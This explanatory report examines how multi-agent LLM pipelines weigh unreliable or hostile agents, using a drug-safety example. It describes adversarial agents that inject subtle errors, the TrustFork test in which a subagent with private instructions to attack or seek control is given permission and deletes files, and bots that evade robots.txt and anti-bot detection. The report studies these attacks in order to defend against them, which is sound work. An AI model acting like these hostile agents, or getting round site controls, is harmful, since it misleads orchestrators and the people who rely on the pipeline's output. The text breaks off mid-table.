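A majority vote can go wrong when weak models outvote a strong one or when models share mistakes. In the legal test, the models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Weak models alone can't explain the result, because 15 independent models with the same average accuracy would have reached about 98% by majority vote. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the votes didn't show which one.

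Weighting the judges differently recovers little of this loss. Kohli tried weighting them by accuracy, and also tried an older statistical method for combining unreliable annotators. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual result and the result expected from independent judges, even when the weights were calculated from the correct answers.

Adding a different kind of model to a panel can supply more independent evidence without making the vote more accurate. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07. A mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for a panel of three leading models, GPT, Claude and Grok. But the small models were much less accurate, so the mixed panel was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. On a second set of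 300 pairs, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

A low average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues showed that the average can fall while the majority vote gets worse if a few judges share a weakness. They recommend using a small set of trusted answers to choose between plain voting and rules that discount judges with shared errors. In their tests on eight sets of factual questions, plain voting won every time.

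### Credibility scores from past rounds

A receiver that doesn't know its agents' accuracies can try to learn them as it goes. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a score that starts at 0.5. After each question the system gives the team's answer a reward *r* between −1 and 1, estimates each agent's contribution *c* to that answer, and updates the score:

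new score = old score × (1 + *ηcr*),

where *η* sets the speed of learning. With *η* = 0.1, an agent with a contribution of 0.6 to a completely wrong answer drops from 0.5 to 0.47. After ten such rounds its score is about 0.27.

If the agents work separately, the system can calculate each agent's contribution as its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average change in the reward from adding the agent's answer to each possible group of the other answers. If the agents talk to one another, removing one would change what the others say, so a separate language model reads the conversation and estimates the contributions. Another language model, the coordinator, then receives the answers and the scores and writes the final answer.

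Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this on teams of five small models, three of which were instructed to introduce subtle errors. GPT-4o mini was the judge. Giving the coordinator scores changed its accuracy by between -7 and +51 percentage points, depending on the model, the task and how the agents communicated. In one arrangement, Qwen2.5's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 65% to 75.5%. The 51-point gain started from an accuracy of 1%, so it mostly reflects how badly that coordinator did without scores.

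A plain majority vote beat the credibility scores on school mathematics, even though most of the team was hostile. The hostile agents sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion, and the judge's mistakes about mathematical reasoning distorted the scores. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o mini with a much smaller judge, Qwen2.5's accuracy on these problems fell by 54%. They acknowledge that if the system needs such a capable judge, it might be simpler to have the judge do the task itself.

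The method therefore depends on reliable feedback after each answer and on a coordinator that the receiver trusts. The drug-safety team could run the coordinator itself, but its feedback would have the same gap as a log of past outcomes, because most wrong "no" answers are never discovered.

### Weights from seed questions

Zheng and Zhang test every model on seed questions in advance. They weight each model in proportion to e^*S*, where *S* is its logarithmic score on those questions, and take the final answer from the weighted average of the models' probabilities.

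If three models typically assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01 to the right answer, their weights are proportional to those probabilities, or about 74%, 25% and 1%. A model that is often confidently wrong loses nearly all its influence.

Averaging probabilities is more cautious than adding log-odds. If two independent agents each give "no" a probability of 0.9, Bayes' rule raises it to about 0.99, but the average stays at 0.9. Averaging wastes evidence when the agents are independent, but is nearly right when they share most of their errors.

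In each of five random splits, the study used a fifth of the questions in each subject as seeds and the rest as the test. The last column of the table shows a harsher test on economics questions, which added five artificial experts that were confidently wrong about the subject to three real models.

| Method | Standard exam | Harder exam | Economics, with corrupted experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 92.3% | 84.2% | 71.6% |
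| Weights from seed questions in each subject | 94.3% | 87.8% | 88.9% |
| Best single model | 93.5% | 88.0% | Not reported |

The weights clearly beat voting when some panel members are bad, but perform almost the same as picking the best model when the others are only weaker. They did reduce confident mistakes. On the harder exam, 1.8% of the panel's answers were wrong with a stated confidence above 70%, compared with 3.3% for the best single model.

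Good seed questions are the main requirement. Accuracy on the harder exam was 85.9% with five seed questions per subject and 87.4% with fifty, compared with 86.5% when each model had a single overall weight. The seeds must also resemble the real work, or an agent that can't read scans could get a high weight on work that involves them. Every agent has to give a probability, not just an answer.

*UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) needs no known answers because it computes scores from the probabilities that the models assigned to their own words. In tests with two models and two kinds of discussion, these scores separated right from wrong answers better than earlier methods did. But the researchers call their signal a heuristic, "not a truth detector", because a model can be confident about something false. An outside vendor also may not release these probabilities.

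### Pipelines with faulty members

Voting requires several agents to answer the same question. Agents in a pipeline usually do different jobs, and the effect of a faulty agent depends on who uses its output.

An error does the most damage when every agent reads it. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) describes tests in which researchers inserted errors into six multi-agent workflows that answered research questions. Accuracy was lower in every combination when the error was in the shared task description than when it reached only one agent. For the drug-safety team, a wrong trial number in the orchestrator's instructions would mislead the searcher, the reader and the reviewer, so their agreement would not show that they were right.

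The pipeline's layout also matters, but the best layout depends on the fault. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) cites an experiment with agents that made deliberate mistakes. Hierarchical teams lost 5.5% of their performance, while two other structures lost 10.5% and 23.7%. Letting agents challenge one another and adding a reviewer recovered up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors.

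Hierarchies did much worse when messages went missing. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), flat teams still completed 94% to 100% of one group of tasks after a message failed to arrive at a certain stage, while hierarchical and sequential teams completed none. A supervisor can probably catch a subordinate's false statement, but if the only message on a route disappears, nobody else can supply its contents.

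In the same study, switching to a flat structure rescued 19% to 27% of the failed runs, while switching the language model rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. Although these figures concern communication faults rather than impostors, they support Bappy and colleagues' claim about pipeline structure better than their own experiment did.

More agents and more links generally help against random failures, according to *ResMAS* (2026). *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) finds that groups of language-model agents cope with faulty members better than groups of traditional software agents. Extra links do not necessarily help against deliberate attacks, because each one also lets a hostile agent reach another agent. In the credibility-score experiments, accuracy fell once five agents had more than seven links between them, which Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute to information overload.

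### How errors accumulate

Suppose the pipeline has to find the trial, download the report, locate the right table, interpret its figures and copy the answer into the summary. If each step is right 95% of the time, the errors are independent, and any error spoils the result, the whole pipeline is right with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

With ten such steps, the figure would be about 60%. For a five-step pipeline to reach 95%, each step would need to be right about 99% of the time.

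Shared errors make a vote less reliable but a chain of steps more reliable. Suppose a pipeline has five steps, each right 95% of the time. If all five failed on the same difficult reports, the pipeline would also be right 95% of the time. If no two steps ever failed on the same report, it would be right only 75% of the time. If the steps failed independently, it would be right 77% of the time, which is close to the worst case.

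The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a later agent may notice the report is about the wrong drug and go back. If a check after every step catches and repairs 80% of errors, each step's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the pipeline is right about 95% of the time. One check at the end that catches 80% of errors would do equally well for a fifth of the effort, but it would probably catch fewer, because a plausible answer about the wrong trial is hard to recognise as wrong without repeating the search.

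### When a check is worth its cost

Let *r* be the probability that an output is right, *L* the loss if the receiver uses a wrong one, and *d* the chance that a check catches an error in time to prevent the loss. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − *r*)*L*. With a check that costs *c*, it is *c* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*)*L*. Checking therefore pays when

*c* < *d*(1 − *r*)*L*.

With *d* = 0.8, *r* = 0.95 and *L* = $1,000, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.05 × $1,000 = $40. A program that searches the report for liver-enzyme results costs far less than $40 to run, so it is worth using. An hour of a physician's time costs more than $40, so it is worth paying for only if a wrong answer would cost more than $1,000, as it easily could in drug safety.

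The rule doesn't account for false alarms. If a check wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers and each false alarm wastes $100, the check's value falls by about $2 per answer.

*r* should be the probability that the answer in question is right, given everything the team has learned. When A says "no" and B and C say "yes", "no" has a 62% chance of being right, and a check is worth about $300. If all three independently say "no", a check is worth $16. But unanimous agreement can make *r* look too high. If nine judges with the error rates in Kohli's study made their errors independently, they would almost never all be wrong, and checking a unanimous answer would be worth about 8 cents. The unanimous answers in the study were actually right 90.9% of the time, which would make a check worth $73.

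*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates when checking the closest votes first is the best policy for a team that can check only some answers. It uses a mathematical model of nine agents, with no actual language models. In ordinary cases, the agents are wrong 20% of the time. In one case out of ten, they rely on the same bad evidence and most of them are wrong. A checker with a 2% error rate reviews about a quarter of the cases.

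| Policy | Final errors if bad evidence misleads 80% of agents | Final errors if it misleads 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| Closest votes first | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Cases chosen at random | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Cases with the largest expected gain first | 7.9% | 6.7% |

When bad evidence misleads 90% of the agents, about 24% of unanimous votes are wrong, so it is best to check those first. When it misleads 80%, only 10% of unanimous votes are wrong, and it is best to check close votes first. Kohli's real judges were wrong on 9.1% of unanimous items, which is nearer the 80% case. A team can find out which case applies to its own agents by checking a random sample of their unanimous answers.

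The checker must not depend on the evidence that misled the agents. In Krishnamaneni's milder case, a checker that is always wrong when the shared evidence is bad leaves an error rate of 11.8% even if it reviews everything, slightly higher than with no checks. If the team's checker reads the same outdated copy of the trial report as the search agents, *d* is zero for that error and the check does not help.

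### Accept, discount, corroborate, check or refuse

A receiver doesn't have to choose between believing the "no" and checking it.

| Response | What the team does with the "no" | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Copies it into the summary table | An error is unlikely or would cost little |
| Discount | Records it with a probability, such as 62% | The reader can act on a probability |
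| Corroborate | Asks another agent | That agent makes different mistakes, and its answer could change what the team does |
| Check | Has somebody read the trial report | The check costs less than *d*(1 − *r*)*L* |
| Refuse | Enters "unknown" | A wrong answer would be much worse than none, and no available check is good enough |

The best response depends as much on the stakes as on the agent. Suppose a check costs $100 and catches 80% of errors, and an "unknown" costs $200 because the physician has to find the answer another way. The expected costs are as follows.

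| Response | *r* = 0.95, *L* = $1,000 | *r* = 0.62, *L* = $1,000 | *r* = 0.62, *L* = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | $50 | $380 | $3,800 |
| Check | $110 | $176 | $860 |
| Refuse | $200 | $200 | $200 |

The team should accept the answer in the first case, check it in the second and refuse it in the third, where even the 20% of errors that the check misses would be too expensive.

Corroboration is useful mainly for deciding which answers to check. If the team has only agent A's "no", with *r* = 0.9 and *L* = $1,000, a check is worth $80. That is less than its $100 price, so the team accepts the answer at an expected cost of $100. If the team asks agent B before deciding and B agrees, the chance that A is right rises to about 95%, and the team accepts. If B disagrees, the chance falls to 79%, a check is worth about $165, and the team pays for one. This policy has an expected cost of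 $78, so the team should be willing to pay B up to $22 for an answer. If B runs the same model as A and makes the same mistakes, B always agrees, so its answer is worth nothing.

Discounting an agent's report takes almost no effort, but it works only if the probability stays with the answer. If a summary table has room only for "yes" or "no", an answer of "no" with 62% probability appears simply as "no", and a physician reading the table can't tell it from an answer that somebody checked.

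## How language models treat the stated identity of a source

The weights in the last section are meant for a program or a careful person to apply. In many pipelines, a language model weighs the answers instead. It reads them as text, with the senders' names and descriptions attached, and writes a conclusion. The drug-safety team's summary agent might read "safety-audited agent: no" and "unaudited agent: yes". Those labels should affect its conclusion only to the extent that audited agents are more accurate about liver findings.

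### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapts a classic psychology experiment in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give a wrong answer. The researchers tested 12 freely downloadable models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine multiple-choice tasks that included a text version of the line judgment, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, the researchers asked again in a fresh session and showed it the answers of seven other scripted participants, who all chose the same wrong option and gave no reasons. The conformity rate is the share of these trials in which the model switched to the majority's wrong answer.

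Without labels, the models conformed in 13.3% of trials. The researchers then added one sentence telling the model which group it belonged to, and put a group label beside each participant's answer.

| Groups | All seven belong to the model's group | All seven belong to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| "Group Blue" and "Group Green" | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI systems and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
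| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The colours had the largest effect, although they carried no information. Participants of the other colour persuaded the models about a quarter as often as participants of the models' own colour. Swapping the colours changed the results by less than a percentage point. The rates for humans (11.8%) and for the model's own family (16.4%) are close enough to 13.3% that the differences could be chance. People react in the same direction but much more strongly. In a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues cite, conformity was 32% without groups, 58% when the majority came from the person's own group and 8% when it came from an opposing one.

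Conforming to peers can be good judgment. On a yes-or-no question, seven independent peers who agree and are each right 70% of the time outweigh a single model that is right 99% of the time, by about 5.9 to 4.6 in log-odds. A model that knows nothing about its peers could therefore have good reason to follow all seven, but it would have no good reason to follow seven peers labeled blue more readily than seven labeled green.

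The majority was wrong in every trial, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the other group is right. A model that ignores green peers would presumably ignore their correct answers too.

### A safety credential in one sentence

Soffer and colleagues next replaced the group labels with a credential. In one version, some participants were "safety-audited" agents and the others "unaudited"; in the second, they were "safety-aligned" or "unaligned". In the prompt, the researchers told the model that it had the credential, that it lacked it, or neither. In some trials, one of the seven participants gave the correct answer. The table shows average conformity over both versions.

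| What the model reads about itself | Seven wrong peers without the credential | Seven wrong peers with it | Six wrong peers with it, one correct peer with it | Six wrong peers with it, one correct peer without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has the credential | 2.9% | 23.5% | 20.6% | 35.8% |
| Nothing | 6.2% | 19.6% | 16.8% | 28.6% |
| It lacks the credential | 11.8% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 23.8% |

The second row shows the effect of the credential most clearly, because the model there has no group of its own. Peers with the credential persuaded it about three times as often as those without it. One of the questions involved classifying a student's proposal about plant growth as a hypothesis. A safety audit has little to do with that task, though it might be weak evidence of care in general.

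The results in the last column are harder to justify. When one of the seven peers switches to the correct answer, the wrong answer loses a supporter and the correct answer gains one, so the model should become less likely to conform, or no more likely if the dissenter's opinion is worthless. Instead, a correct dissenter without the credential raised conformity from 19.6% to 28.6%, and from 23.5% to 35.8% when the model shared the majority's credential. The models behaved as though an uncredentialed peer's support counted against an answer, which would make sense only if such peers were wrong more often than a random guess. In the drug-safety pipeline, an unaudited agent that correctly reported liver damage could make the summary agent more confident in the audited agents' "no".

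All these models had to answer immediately. When the researchers asked them to explain their reasoning first, conformity without labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. With group labels it was 8.1% for the model's own group and 5.6% for the other group, and neither figure differs clearly from 6.7%. Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning neutralises both effects, but when they compared the two groups directly, the gap shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 2.4, and its 95% interval (1.2 to 3.7) still excludes zero. They didn't test the credentials with reasoning, so the 35.8% may not apply to models that reason before they answer. They also cite evidence that reasoning makes models less willing to accept the majority's answer when it is right.

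Larger models also conformed less often. In trials without labels, the four largest models conformed about 7% of the time and the smallest Llama 40.8%. These are all older models, and the newest commercial ones might conform less often.

### How a model's name changes who gets the work

Besides choosing between answers, an orchestrator decides which agents may change files or run programs. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrustFork, a benchmark that measures how displayed names affect those decisions. In each of its 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator directs four subagents, which do parts of the job. One has private instructions to ignore a danger, carry out an attack or seek control, and the other three work for the user. The orchestrator can't change anything itself, so harm can occur only if it lets a subagent act.

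The orchestrator sees a label for each subagent, which gives the model's name, its tier (a company's strongest model or a cheaper one) or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family, depending on the task. The labels are true in some tasks, swapped in others and hidden in the rest. In one task, a user asks for more disk space and suggests an installed cleaning tool, whose script deletes every cache directory. When the family labels were swapped, a subagent from another company was labeled as part of the orchestrator's family. It received permission to run the tool and deleted the directories. The subagent that actually belonged to the family only inspected the script, and another subagent checked the result after the deletion.

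Across eight orchestrators, false labels gave the risky subagent more influence.

| What happened | True labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator received the risky answer (family labels) | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| The risky subagent's answer determined what the agents did (family labels) | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| The orchestrator gave the risky subagent work (model names) | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| The orchestrator consulted the risky subagent first (tiers) | 12.3% | 33.9% |

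Some of this difference could come from the models behind the labels rather than from the labels themselves. Each task uses one of four line-ups of subagents, and in the paired examples that Mao and colleagues print, the line-up changes along with the label.

The study's best-known figure is that orchestrators still adopted the risky subagent's advice or let it act in 72.0% of cases after another subagent had contradicted it. This is an average over 16 combinations of an orchestrator and a harness, the software that runs the agents and passes messages between them, with results ranging from 48.0% to 100%. It measures how often orchestrators disregard a contradiction whatever the labels, so it doesn't isolate the effect of identity. Exchanging model names tests that effect more directly, and it raised adoption of the risky advice after a contradiction from 58.0% to 69.9%. The failure seems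 to have been uncommon, since Mao and colleagues count 760 runs of this kind among 27,826.

In TrustFork, consulting more subagents didn't solve the problem. When the orchestrator had to hear all four and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. The orchestrator still preferred the risky answer in 24.0% of tasks after a correction by a subagent of the same family, compared with 3.3% after a correction from another family. Soffer and colleagues found nearly the reverse with an outside dissenter, perhaps because their scripted peers could give only a letter, while TrustFork's subagents could give reasons.

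Mao and colleagues then tried three remedies with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3. They hid the labels, attested them (kept them and proved them genuine), or required a check before any change. The scores below measure harm in the final state of the computer, so higher scores are worse.

| Harness | No remedy | Labels hidden | Labels attested | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
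| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Harm was higher with attestation in all three harnesses, though only negligibly in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues explain that attestation keeps the label and makes it more credible. This is plausible, because the danger lay in one subagent's private instructions, and proving the name of its model doesn't verify those.

Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures (eight in each of three harnesses), while attesting them improved 11. Most of these measures describe the process, such as whether the orchestrator noticed a danger or revised its decision after new evidence. On final harm, hiding the labels did slightly worse than no remedy in two of the three harnesses. Hiding the labels therefore improved the orchestrator's handling of evidence most consistently, but the test doesn't show that it prevents harm.

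### Learning whom to trust from a record

A source's name is better evidence when the receiver knows how the source has performed in the past. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use such records. Before each new question, a model received five earlier questions with its peers' answers but not the correct answers, so it had to infer which peers had been right.

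The first tests used two peers, one always right and one always wrong. The researchers trained two small models by rewarding correct final answers, and accuracy mostly rose. To test whether the models had learned whom to trust, the researchers then swapped the peers' behaviour on the new question only, so that the peer with the perfect record was now wrong. A model that relied on the record would have done far worse. When the peers showed their reasoning, Qwen 2.5's accuracy in mathematics fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, which suggests that it judged the new answers and largely ignored the record. It also depended heavily on its peers, and its accuracy fell from 73.0% to 5.4% when both were wrong and gave no reasoning.

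Zhou and colleagues fixed much of this by splitting the task into two steps. In the first, the model sees only the history and names the most reliable peer. In the second, it sees that name, the new question and the new answers, but not the history. Training rewards the correct name in the first step and the correct answer in the second. With peers who gave no reasoning, Qwen's accuracy rose from 73.0% to 81.1% in mathematics and from 75.7% to 89.2% in programming. Rewarding the correct name without splitting the task lowered its mathematics score to 62.2%, because the model learned to guess the name from the new answers.

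Larger models benefited without extra training when most peers were deceptive. With one truthful peer and three that gave plausible wrong answers, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.4% on 90 questions without the history and 97.8% with the two-step method. Results with ordinary peers were mixed. In one comparison, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 90.0% to 85.0% on 40 hard science questions, a difference of only two questions.

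*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured trust by how much models would spend to check other agents' answers. In the game, four agents each know the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and they need the combination of all four answers to escape. An agent can spend a coin to solve another agent's puzzle itself. An agent that submits a wrong combination dies, but if no agent submits a combination, a random agent dies. Three of the agents run the model under test, and the fourth follows a script. To separate distrust from general caution, Chen compared each model to a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games.

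| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with a partner that was always right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 |

The first four models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking, which hurt its survival in the games where the partner sometimes failed. Its agents survived 43.8% of the time, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5.1, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody submitted an answer.

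Models reacted differently to a partner's mistake. After one failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at that partner's puzzle, up from 7%. The two Claude models mostly went back to checking every agent, including those that had made no mistake. The timing of mistakes also mattered more than it should have. Claude Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner after two consecutive failures, but 24% after two failures four games apart, even though the second failure was more recent in the latter case. Chen suggests that the models keep trust as a compressed story, in which two adjacent failures become "unreliable". But the agents never saw the partner's answers and had to infer its mistakes, so consecutive ones may simply have been easier to detect. The samples are also small, with five runs for the reliable partner and about ten for each pattern of failures.

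### Recognising a reliable partner and relying on it correctly

A model can identify the best source and still give it too much or too little weight. The leading models in Zhou and colleagues' study identified the reliable peer with over 85% precision. But when the researchers had that peer answer the new question incorrectly, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%.

Some fall in accuracy is reasonable, because a good record is a reason to follow a peer that then turns out to be wrong. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how much weight the record deserved. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, it puts the chance of another success at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so five right answers out of five give 6/7, or about 86%. Gemini 3 Flash answering alone scored 85.6% and 90.0% on the study's two tests, so the record justified treating the peer as roughly an equal. A fall of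 more than 40% suggests that the model often gave up an answer it would have got right by itself. The test is a worst case, since a peer with that record would rarely be wrong on every new question.

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, separated the two skills more precisely. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate, check, help or take over. The prompt states all the costs and the rules for the partner's behaviour, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step. If *h* is everything the model has seen so far and *a* is an action, the expected total cost is

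*Q*(*h*, *a*) = expected cost of *a* now + expected cost of the best decisions afterwards,

and the best action is the one with the lowest *Q*. The second term matters because an action can reveal how good the partner is.

They also gave seven models 36 pairs of histories, such as one in which the partner had succeeded and one in which it had failed. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash correctly changed or kept their choice between the two histories in all 36 pairs. But Sonnet made the best choice in both histories in only 86.1% of pairs, DeepSeek in 94.4% and Gemini in 97.2%. In one pair, the cheapest policy was to keep the standard contract after a success and switch to a performance-based one after a failure. Sonnet and Gemini chose the performance-based contract after the success and a guaranteed one after the failure, so they chose more protection after the worse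 history but too much in both.

Many models also paid for checks that weren't worth the price. In 32 scenarios where every available check cost more than it could save, Sonnet bought one 29 times and Gemini 26 times. In one of these scenarios, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later costs by only 0.046. Sonnet also missed cheaper ways to learn how reliable a partner was. In 15 scenarios, the best first move was to divide the work in a way that cost slightly more at first but would reveal the partner's reliability, and Sonnet chose it only once.

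GPT-5.6 Sol did much better, making the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of scenarios. As an orchestrator in TrustFork under OpenCode, the same model left a contradicted risky subagent in charge in 48.6% of the relevant cases, which was still the lowest rate in that harness. The tasks differ in many ways, but it probably matters a great deal that Chu and Huang supply the probabilities and costs, while TrustFork's orchestrator has to infer them from labels and messages. A team therefore can't assume that a model that does well when given these numbers will weigh its sources well in ordinary work.

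### Keeping names away from the model

These findings support using ordinary software to verify identity and showing the model the content without the names. Models react to labels that carry no information about accuracy and, unlike ordinary software, can't verify a credential that reaches them as text.

The first premise is well supported for small open models and somewhat less so for leading ones, because the line-ups in TrustFork change. The second premise is hard to dispute, since any sender can write "safety-audited" in a message. A model could call a tool to check the claim, but then software would be doing the verification. Soffer and colleagues also recommend authentication outside the model. The third premise holds for any sender that signs its messages, and signing also keeps out forged identities.

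The conclusion also depends on models doing better work without the names. Of these five studies, only the test with MiniMax-M3 addresses this directly, and its results on final harm were mixed.

Even with names hidden, majorities persuaded the models in 13.3% of trials, so Soffer and colleagues suggest that each agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. A model may also recognise a source from its writing, and a long report might reveal more than a one-word "no". Soffer and colleagues cite research in which models recognised text they had written and preferred it.

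In the drug-safety pipeline, the division could work as follows.

1. **A program checks the credentials.** It verifies each signature and discards answers that fail.
2. **The program looks up the records.** It finds each agent's error rate on this kind of report, for the version that answered.
3. **The program combines simple answers.** For "yes" or "no", it calculates the probability itself, without a language model.
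4. **A model reads the longer answers.** The program replaces the senders' names with neutral codes, such as "Source 1", and removes claims about credentials.
5. **The program restores the names.** The physician can then see who supplied each finding.

### What the model loses

Hiding names can introduce errors, because identity can be useful evidence. In the last section's example, a model that saw the three answers without names would probably choose agents B and C's answer, even though A's "no" is more likely to be right. A well-informed reader who saw the names would avoid that error.

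The objection is right about records, but much weaker about brands and badges. The models in Zhou and colleagues' study learned from peers called Jack, Mary, Tony and George, and Chen's agents were A, B, C and D. Those names only connected each answer with earlier ones from the same source, and a neutral code does this equally well if it stays the same from one question to the next. An orchestrator might still need to know which subagent is the strongest model to assign it the hardest work, but MiniMax-M3 showed no sign of needing this information. With the labels hidden, it completed the user's tasks slightly better in all three harnesses, although the average task under OpenCode took 270 seconds instead of 153.

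Some useful facts don't fit into a code or a track record. Two vendors may resell the same model, an agent may be unable to read scans, or a vendor may have the drug's manufacturer as a client. The program can act on many such facts before the model receives any input, for instance by counting the two resold answers as one or sending a scanned report to a person. But somebody has to anticipate each fact and write a rule for it, whereas a model given the vendor's name might detect a conflict of interest that nobody had listed.

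The program could instead give the model the relevant probabilities. Chu and Huang supplied the exact probability that each partner was reliable in 24 scenarios. In matched decisions, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. For a yes-or-no question, it is safer to let the program do the whole calculation. The model generally has to handle longer answers, because no formula can merge two paragraphs that disagree about what a table of liver enzymes means. The second step of Zhou and colleagues' method, which gives the model a verdict on neutrally named peers, is close to what the team would need. It usually improved the model's answers, but it also made Gemini 3 Flash easy to mislead when the trusted peer was wrong.

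Hiding identity is hardest to justify for a new vendor with no record. Its brand or audit may be the only evidence available, and the team may have good reason to expect audited agents to make fewer errors. The program can use past test results to set how much that evidence counts. If audited agents were right on 85% of the team's past test questions and unaudited ones on 80%, their starting weights would be 1.73 and 1.39. An audit would then raise a new vendor's weight by about a quarter until the team had tested the vendor's own agent.

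## Identifying undeclared bots and auditing what agents did

Signatures, tokens and proofs help a receiver only when the sender presents them, and many bots don't. Suppose the journal database in the drug-safety example has a public website, and its visitors include a physician, the vendor's search agent and a program that is copying every article. If the search agent signs its requests, the website can identify it. The physician and the copying program don't sign theirs, so the website has to tell them apart some other way.

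The website can block a bot once it recognises that the visitor is one, but to send somebody a bill or a complaint, it also has to learn whose bot it is. Reconstructing what a bot did is a separate problem that requires records. If the drug-safety team discovers six months later that the search agent's "no" was wrong, it may know whose agent sent the answer but, without records, not how the agent reached it.

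### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documents of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. The agents include chat assistants, browser agents and business platforms.

| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| No clear statement about how they behave on websites | 16 |
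| Publish a stable User-Agent label and their internet addresses | 7 |
| Use a label like the Chrome browser's and a home or local address | 6 |
| Sign their web requests | 1 |

Of the 30 agents, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, using the general standard for web signatures that Web Bot Auth builds on. For the other 29, a website can at best check a request's IP address against a published list.

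Staufer and colleagues based these figures on documents and didn't test the agents. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments, so some agents may disclose more than their documents state. The table also counts products rather than visits, so the one signing agent among the 30 could account for much more or much less than 3% of agent traffic. Other agents may have begun signing since the end of 2025.

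Most measurements of bot traffic come from companies that sell tools for managing bots. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reports that AI systems made up 0.5% of human and AI visitors at the start of 2025 and 2% by the second quarter. Known Agents' *2025 Year In Review* attributes about 40% of website traffic to bots and 29% of that bot traffic to AI-related bots, which is roughly 12% of the total. The two AI figures probably differ because the companies track different websites and count differently. Both companies also miss the bots most relevant here, those they mistake for people.

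Some bots that the companies do recognise ignore robots.txt, the file in which a website asks bots to stay away from certain pages. TollBit found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed the file in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. Developers disagree about whether the file applies to an agent acting for a user. According to Staufer and colleagues, the AI search company Perplexity argues that its assistant works just like a human assistant, and the developer of another agent, BrowserUse, advertises that it gets past anti-bot systems.

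### Detecting bots by their behaviour

A website can try to recognise an undeclared bot from how it moves the pointer, how fast it fills in forms, the order in which it opens pages and small inconsistencies in what its browser reports. An agent that operates an ordinary browser from its user's home removes several of these clues. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer claims that website operators can no longer tell people, legitimate agents and scrapers apart.

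Websites can sometimes recognise agents that don't identify themselves. In September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, although Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who had sent Muse to shop there saw a popup about an unauthorised AI agent, so Amazon could recognise at least some of the visits. We don't know from this episode how many other visits Amazon missed or how many human customers saw the popup by mistake, and a small journal publisher has far fewer resources for detecting agents.

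Even an accurate detector will flag many people, because most visitors are people. Let *q* be the share of visitors that are undeclared agents, *d* the share of those agents that the detector flags, and *f* the share of people it flags by mistake. The share of flagged visitors who are people is then

*f*(1 − *q*) / (*f*(1 − *q*) + *dq*).

Suppose a detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. The table applies these invented rates to 10,000 visitors, using the traffic companies' figures for *q* and treating all agents as undeclared.

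| Share of agents among visitors | Agents flagged | People flagged | People as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
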